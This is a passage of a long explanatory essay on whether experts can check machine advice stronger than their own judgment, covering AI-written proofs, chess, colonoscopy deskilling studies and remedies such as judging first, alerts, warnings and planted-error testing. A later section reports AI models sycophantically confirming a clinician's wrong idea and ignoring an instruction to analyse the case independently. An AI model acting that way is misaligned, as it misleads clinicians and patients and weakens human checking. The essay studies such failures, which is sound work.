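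For other AI proofs, it has been harder to confirm that the theorem proved is the one announced. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how much time computers need to solve certain logic problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a weaker theorem than the company announced. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed version.

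Neither point casts doubt on what Lean verified. But someone who reads only the announcement is also relying on a comparison of the proof with the paper, which Lean did not make. If copies of the same model write the proof and make that comparison, they may share a misunderstanding, just as a radiologist and her software may misread the same scan.

### Correct, but not understood

Until recently, mathematicians usually checked a proof by understanding it. They can check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it. Torres describes a *Quanta* report, written before the communities had finished their checks, that predicted mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its main ideas to take years.

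On the day that Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human author. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. A reader can show that a proof is incomplete by finding one real gap, but has to follow every step to confirm that it is sound. Without a formal version, nobody could have confirmed a correct proof of that length nearly as fast.

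The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have had to decide what authors should understand about their own papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 conference writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems, and that the authors may not understand the problem, the field, or why anyone wanted an answer. The committee also feared a sharp rise in submissions. The previous two conferences each received about 800 papers, and STOC now lists 1,665 for 2027.

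STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use. The listed authors must all be human and take full responsibility for the paper, and nobody may appear on more than five submissions. The authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work.

STOC's author video tests the authors' understanding separately from the paper's correctness. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare their slides with AI, but one of them has to give the talk and appear on screen. The talk should cover the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties, and it may not supply a step that is missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, even one that correctly proves an important theorem.

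In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow supports using a video to check that at least one author understands the paper. He thinks reviewers would probably notice if an author were reading a script written by AI. He worries more that judging papers by their videos will harm people who aren't native English speakers and could strengthen unconscious biases.

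The video also doesn't test whether speakers can answer basic questions about their papers, which is one of the committee's worries. An author could learn to present a proof fairly well without being able to say what happens if one assumption changes. A short live conversation would be a better test but hard to arrange for 1,665 papers.

When a computer has verified every step of a proof, somebody still has to judge whether the definitions are the right ones, and people who know the field are more likely to notice a missing condition. Mathematicians have had more than a century to become familiar with the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved, so they can check whether a formal version states it correctly. When an AI system proposes a new concept and proves a theorem about it, there may be no agreed statement to compare with the formal one.

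### A test that is cheaper than the solution

An expert who can't match a machine's skill can still check its answer if there is a test that takes less work than solving the problem and that a wrong answer would fail. Lean provides such a test for proofs. Computer scientists study the difference between checking and solving in the P versus NP problem, which is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but P versus NP remains open.

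Chess has such a test for only some moves. To confirm a forced checkmate in four moves, a player has to examine every reply the opponent could make, and the opponent replies three times. If the opponent has only two legal replies each time, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 lines to examine, which a patient person who knows the rules can manage. If the opponent has 30 legal replies each time, there are 27,000 lines.

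Chong and colleagues' participants saw only the suggested move. If they had also seen the moves that were supposed to follow, they could have checked some good suggestions that they could not have found themselves. The bad suggestions would not have led to a winning line.

AlphaZero's bishop move has no comparable test. Its value depends on a small weakness that matters several moves later, and the opponent has many reasonable replies at each step. A grandmaster can follow the main line and find it convincing, but he can't examine all the other lines. In such a position he has to rely partly on the engine's track record.

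Even a beginner can check an engine's record by counting how many games it has won. The record shows how good the engine usually is, which is enough reason to prefer its advice to one's own judgment. But it can't show whether a particular move is one of the engine's rare mistakes, and it goes out of date if the engine changes. Chong and colleagues' participants had experience with a good adviser on 20 puzzles, and that experience misled them when the adviser became a bad one.

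Much professional work is like the bishop move, which is harder to check than the checkmate. If software reads scans better than any radiologist, a biopsy can still test a tumour that it reports. But when the software finds nothing, a radiologist who searches the scan again is a weaker reader checking a stronger one, and the only easy test may be to wait and see whether the patient becomes ill.

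## Does relying on machine advice weaken the skill needed to check it?

A radiologist who checks software that reads scans better than she does starts at a disadvantage, and years of working with it may make her worse at reading scans. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the classic version of this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about industrial plants where computers handled normal operation and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Designers automated these plants partly because they thought people were unreliable, but they left the operator every task they couldn't automate, often including the hardest ones.

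Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator moves an industrial plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting the target. After years of only watching a screen, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner again, and he has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. If a reading then looks odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or he misjudged his last adjustment.

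Operators who start after a plant is automated may never learn the skill needed to check the machine. People learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to learn.

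Even a skilled operator may not be paying attention. Bainbridge cites research showing that highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor for problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

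How far the argument applies to advice depends on how much of the task the person still does. Bainbridge's operator no longer runs the plant. A radiologist who reads every scan before looking at the software's output gets as much practice as before, but one who reads closely only where the software has marked something loses much of that practice.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People searching for something miss it more often if it seldom appears. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images like those from an airport baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that rarity mainly makes people demand more evidence before they report a target, and affects their ability to tell targets from clutter less.

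The effect also appears among radiologists. In a study published in 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because a test session differs from a working day in other ways. For example, a false alarm in a test doesn't lead to a biopsy.

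Someone checking software is looking for its mistakes, which become rarer as the software improves. In their review of research on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley list a machine's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

Demanding more evidence from a better machine is partly sensible, since the break-even rule requires it. Suppose only two answers are possible, and a checker has a d′ of 2, which is fairly good discrimination between right and wrong advice. She always demands the amount of evidence that will give the most right answers overall. The calculated results are:

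| Machine's accuracy | Share of its errors she corrects | Its errors left in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67% | About 800 |
| 95% | 32% | About 340 |
| 99% | 10% | About 90 |

Her discrimination is the same in every row. The most accurate software makes the fewest errors, but she is much more likely to miss each one. If she treated a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm, she would catch more of the errors at each level of accuracy, but the share she caught would still fall as the software improved.

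### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists try to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

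Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from roughly the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

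The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, nobody assigned endoscopists to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more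 than a third of the patients had come for the examination.

Detection rates with the software on give another reason for doubt. A randomised trial had found that this device raised detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original rate of 28.4% to about 34%. But endoscopists in the Polish centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the software. Either they had become worse even with its help, or the patients had changed in ways that lowered detection both with and without it.

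Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, at one of them from 39.7% to about 28%.

The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063, compared with 0.062). If they became worse at finding growths, they seem to have missed mostly less dangerous ones. However, advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change in how often they were found.

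Even if exposure to the software caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, especially for people who were still practising it on every "off" day. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinicians become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without the software they are used to. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using such software. A doctor who is used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less thoroughly when the software is off.

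### Later results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

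| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced group. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. For the experienced group, a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the margin of error, so the trial rules out a very large loss of skill but not a moderate one.

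The trial differed somewhat from the Polish study. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it by the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm might be temporary and disappear once endoscopists stop using the software. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. Their measure also ignored polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists got worse at finding. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

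A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely because its endoscopists worked both with and without detection software during the same period. In Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), one hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without software did not decline. Endoscopists who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide some harm caused by the software.

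In February 2026, the Japanese team wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that the studies of deskilling differed too much in length, participants and methods to support definite conclusions. That still seems right. The Polish result is a warning sign, but neither of the two studies that might have confirmed it did so.

None of the three studies tested whether doctors caught the software's mistakes. How well doctors find growths without software is a reasonable stand-in for part of that ability, because when the software misses a growth, the doctor has to find it herself. But a doctor may search differently when she knows the software is running.

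### Learners who could ask for the answer

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers can randomly assign them to different kinds of help. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani did this in a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students, which Poulidis describes in *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge).

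All the students played training games on the same app, alongside lessons with their usual coaches. At important moments, the app alerted them that the position contained an excellent move, but not which one. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the move or showed them the one they had missed. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the app, the only difference between the two groups was that half of the students also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

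The students without the button improved by 64% over the 12 weeks, and those with it improved by 30%. These percentages depend on how the researchers scored performance, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than either figure alone. The students with the button did better in the early training games, when they could ask for moves, but worse in tests without help.

They also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using the button made success less satisfying. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, 24% fewer games would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. The remaining 19-point gap would then come from learning less in each game.

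The harm came from asking for help with problems that were difficult for a student but within reach. Requests for help with very easy or very hard problems made little difference. This fits the theory of deliberate practice, because asking for help let students skip the effort of finding the move themselves. But students chose when to ask, so this finding is less certain than the overall difference between the groups.

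Advanced players came to rely on the button just as beginners did. The button reduced learning less among more motivated students, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even the most motivated learned less with it than without it. The students recognised that they were relying on the button too much, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

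Both groups got better at chess, so the experiment shows that help can slow the growth of a skill, not that it destroys one. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a smaller trial that found a similar problem. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that matters directly for checking an assistant's work.

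Trainees don't always lose out from using machine advice. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with detection software later did better on quality measures than those trained without it. The study compared only six doctors and used past records instead of assigning the training. A plausible reason for the difference is that the software points to a growth while the trainee is looking at the bowel, so she can learn what she overlooked, whereas the chess button let students stop looking.

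A trainee who always has the software may also seem better than she is. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at sites that received the software and fell slightly at the others. The study did not test what the doctors could do without the software. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on the software and that it could hide their lack of skill until someone takes it away.

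### Forgetting and not looking

Working professionals have shown clear signs of forgetting in a case much like Bainbridge's, where a machine had taken over the work itself. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had spent more than ten years using an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered a single group, but the result is unsurprising after a decade without practice.

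There is only weak evidence that experts lose skill when they still do the task and receive advice on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study, which lasted a few months and may have measured a change in the patients rather than in the clinicians' skill. The chess and coding experiments are good evidence that people learn less when they can ask for answers, but they don't show that established experts lose what they know.

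There is better evidence for inattention among practising experts. The mammogram experiment tested working radiologists on the same cases under both conditions, and the difference was large. The experiment concerned rare cancers, so applying its result to rare software errors is an inference. The inference is reasonable, because an overlooked tumour on a scan marked "nothing found" is both a rare cancer and a rare software error.

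An expert who has stopped looking carefully can recover quickly, like the radiologists who saw the gorilla on a second look. But a second look may not help an accountant who has forgotten a procedure, or a programmer who never learned to find faults in code, recognise an error.

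## What helps experts check advice?

If a hospital told its radiologists to be more suspicious of their software, they would probably catch more of its errors but also reject more of its right answers. A remedy that improves discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, is more valuable. Several remedies have raised people's scores in experiments, but scores can also rise without any improvement in discrimination if people follow a good machine more often.

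### Judging before seeing the advice

One precaution is to hide the machine's answer until the person has recorded her own, so that she can compare the two and notice when they disagree. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They randomly assigned people either to diagnose a skin condition from each image before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see the image and the suggestion together. When the suggestion was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen it from the start.

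That could simply mean that people defend an answer once they have given it. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* provides better evidence about whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses with advice from the start, with advice after a first diagnosis, or with none. Those who got advice after a first diagnosis did best, and those without advice did worst. Diagnosing first made physicians better at telling good advice from bad. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them, which they wouldn't have done if they were just defending their first answer. They had studied the clinical information more thoroughly and thought harder about the AI's reasons.

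Seeing advice early may also make experts neglect information that the machine doesn't use. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Without AI predictions, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the radiologists could see the predictions, this relationship reversed. Radiologists might avoid this problem by reading the history and forming a view before they see the prediction.

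Other experiments suggest that it's better to show the advice first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who used the AI from the start averaged 85%. Those who answered alone first averaged 75%, then 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which is less likely to be chance. The only study in Jackson and colleagues' review that tested the order also found better performance when the advice came first.

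These results conflict less than they seem to. On its own, the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored at least as well as either group of physicians did with its help, so anything that made physicians agree with it more would tend to raise their scores. The researchers didn't deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence about how many errors a physician would catch.

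People who have already committed to an answer may also resist good advice. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Making their own diagnosis first helped them on cases of medium difficulty but could make them do worse on hard ones. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, since a senior doctor may take a contradiction as a challenge to her authority. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors rarely gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's. With the AI's help, they included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it, but the AI alone did so in 77.1%.

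Judging first therefore suits a checker who is roughly as good as the machine or has information it lacks. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians who judged first took about a minute longer per case, on top of ten and a half minutes, although the difference was not statistically significant. People in a busy clinic might also type a quick guess just to unlock the advice, instead of judging the case themselves.

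### Alerts without answers

A machine can also point out when a decision needs careful thought without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. The participants played full games. In some games, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it indicated only that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

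Both kinds of help were better than none. Telling players which move to make improved that move more than only alerting them that a good move existed, but the players who were told then made more mistakes and took longer over their next decisions. Players who received only the alert slowed down and also played better afterwards. The alert alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Less experienced players gained less from it, presumably because an alert doesn't help someone who can't find the move.

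Poulidis and colleagues think that players put in less effort when given the move, so they were less prepared for what came next. The recommended move may also have led to positions they did not understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong engine's best move depends on equally strong moves afterwards, which a human player may fail to find. For example, AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 is of little use to someone who doesn't see the queen sacrifice it prepares.

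The experiment doesn't show that alerts improve discrimination, because the chess advice was highly accurate and players had almost no errors to catch. An alert doesn't give the person a wrong answer to copy, but it can fail to appear when it should. For example, a radiologist whose software circles suspicious areas without naming a diagnosis has to judge each circle herself. But she may search less carefully where there are no circles, because she takes their absence to mean that nothing was found there.

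Withholding an AI's advice on some cases can also change how people respond to the rest. When Wolczynski and colleagues had an AI withhold its advice on some personal-finance decisions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice they did receive, while others tended to accept less. The AI withheld advice at random, and its advice was always sound, so what changed was mainly people's willingness to accept it. A system that withheld its least reliable advice would help more directly by removing some errors before anyone had to catch them.

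### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning that software makes mistakes doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (June 2026) reported a trial of more specific warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

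In the trial, a comparison group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning, and the group that saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

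In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the team's first trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The warnings may therefore offset around half of such a drop, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it can't show whether the physicians were better at telling right advice from wrong. Because half the recommendations were wrong, even general suspicion of the advice can raise the score. By the break-even rule, a person improves on a machine that is right half the time if she corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than she wrongly changes of its right ones. A more accurate machine would be much harder to improve on. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the benefit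 could have come from either.

The traffic light will fail when the models make the same mistake. Suppose ChatGPT gives 100 wrong recommendations, and each of the three other models overlooks 20% of them. If the models err independently, all three overlook fewer than one of the 100 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). But if 15 of the errors come from a misconception that all the models share, and the models err independently on the other 85, all three overlook about 16. A physician would see a green light beside those 16 errors and have good reason to trust it.

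Models may share mistakes because they were trained on largely the same text. The trial could not test this well because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to agree with those errors. A fairer test would use mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own.

People also tend to treat agreement as proof. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, GPT-5.1 gave both verdicts, one on the photographs and one on the specifications. Showing people verdicts that agreed reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%, while showing them verdicts that disagreed made almost no difference. People may find it easier to act on a colour that means "doubt this" than on a disagreement they have to interpret themselves.

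### Explanations and richer displays

Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, although designers often hope that giving the machine's reasons will help people spot errors.

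Mishra and colleagues' experiment shows that an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone find errors. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before but were not dealers. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict on whether a price was reasonable. Those with the most detailed display also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications, with a written explanation for each verdict.

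| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| All verdicts, with explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People with the richest display agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose because the AI was right on 75% of the cars, but they would have done better by copying it every time. Calculated from the figures, d′, the measure of discrimination, was about 0.3 for the plain display and 0.4 for the rich one, a difference too small to mean much. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave people no new evidence about the car. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer.

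Experts may benefit more from reasons for advice because they can compare them with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The table gives ranges because the rates depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

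| Format of advice | AI's first answer right | Radiologists followed right advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors, but the table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning, so the reasoning seems mainly to have made radiologists more willing to accept right answers.

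The formats also differed in how often the advice was right. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which all the formats were equally right or wrong. The figure for wrong advice with step-by-step reasoning comes from only four cases. The clearest reason for caution in the results is the ranked list, whose five named possibilities may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth.

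Xu and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution. They compared a plain prediction with three kinds of explanation: highlighted areas of the image, similar images, and written reasons in ordinary language. Wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points with the plain prediction and by 21.1 points with the written reasons. The physicians gained most from the plain prediction.

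### Training

Training people to judge their own ability might help them decide when to take advice, because they would know when they are likely to be wrong. Liu reanalysed an experiment by He and colleagues in which 249 people solved two batches of logic problems with an AI's help, and some took a tutorial between the batches. Among people who had misjudged their performance at first, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14 after the tutorial. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, since the figure leaves out people who had judged themselves correctly.

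The tutorial did not detectably improve their answers when the AI was wrong. The estimated effect was a loss of 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0. People may have learned how often they were wrong without learning which answers were wrong. Even someone who knows which answers are wrong needs the skill to find better ones.

General lessons about AI have a similar weakness. The AI course that physicians took before Qazi and colleagues' first trial did not fully protect them from planted errors. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies of how clinicians' knowledge of AI affected their decisions. In one it had no effect, and in the other it made performance worse. Practice at the task itself, on cases with known answers, has a better rationale, because a radiologist who reads scans more accurately will more often have the right answer to compare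 with the software's when the software is wrong.

### Pooling independent judgements

An organisation can also have the person and the machine each give an answer and combine the two with a fixed rule, so that nobody has to judge the advice. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a test of this idea led by Nikolas Zöller. His team analysed over 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and five AI models made for more than 2,100 written cases with known answers. They then combined these diagnoses to simulate groups of different sizes.

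Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the individual professionals on average, but mixed groups of people and models did better than groups of only people or only models. Adding one model to a human group, or one person to a group of models, raised the group's accuracy substantially. When the AI models failed, a person often knew the right diagnosis.

The advantage was clearest for open-ended questions with many possible answers, because independent errors are less likely to match when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. With only two possible answers, they agree on the right one in 49% of cases and on the wrong one in 9%, so an answer they agree on is right about 84% of the time. If each error could be any of ten equally likely wrong diagnoses, they agree on a wrong one in only 0.9% of cases, and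 an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time.

This works only if the judgements are separate. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer had influenced it anyway. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician's wrong idea can steer the model, whose confident reply then seems to confirm it. The paper suggests recording both judgements before either side sees the other's, but presents this as an idea to test. Giving the AI only the case, without the clinician's answer, would be safer than telling it to ignore that answer.

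Zöller's team tested diagnosis using written cases, and did not study real patients or treatment. Pooling also takes more work than using one checker, because each case needs several judgements. Under a fixed rule for combining judgements, the one person who knows something unusual and important about a case can be outvoted, so an organisation still needs a way to deal with such information.

### Testing checkers with planted errors

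An organisation can find out how well its staff check advice by giving them some recommendations it knows are wrong. Liu proposes a general procedure. The organisation decides which result it wants to protect, such as diagnostic accuracy, and measures how well people do without advice on comparable cases. It then introduces a defined fault in the advice and measures the effect. It also tests people with correct advice, because otherwise a remedy could look successful just by making them ignore the machine.

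A hospital could test whether radiologists catch wrong advice by planting errors in the software's advice on old scans from patients whose diagnosis later became certain. This would put no current patient at risk. The best errors to plant are ones the software has really made, because invented errors may fall on easier scans than the ones software tends to get wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* recommends synthetic cases as a cheap way to test clinicians before a system enters use. However, its cases were written descriptions, so they can't test whether a radiologist would notice a faint tumour on a scan.

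A small test can only roughly measure how often an expert catches errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues' experiment used 12 planted errors. If a radiologist caught six of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. With 50 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. But people miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test with many errors close together will overstate how well they do in practice. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, 100 errors require 10,000 cases. Twenty radiologists could read 500 each, mixed into several months of ordinary work. This would measure the group's rate fairly well, but not any individual's.

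The same test can compare remedies. Suppose a hospital's software is right 95% of the time, and the hospital tries out a warning light. The results for 10,000 cases might look like this invented example:

| | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors corrected, out of 500 | 200 (40%) | 275 (55%) |
| Right answers spoiled, out of 9,500 | 190 (2%) | 380 (4%) |
| Net change in right answers | +10 | −105 |

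The radiologists catch many more errors with the light, but their d′ rises only from about 1.8 to 1.9. They have mostly become more suspicious, and they now make the software's results worse. The light could still be worthwhile for scans marked "nothing found" if the same figures held for those scans and a missed tumour did more than about two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm.

The people being tested could also learn from planted errors. A radiologist who learns the same day that she accepted a wrong result gets feedback she seldom gets in ordinary work, especially about missed tumours. None of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review gave clinicians feedback on their performance, so whether feedback helps them check AI advice remains largely untested.
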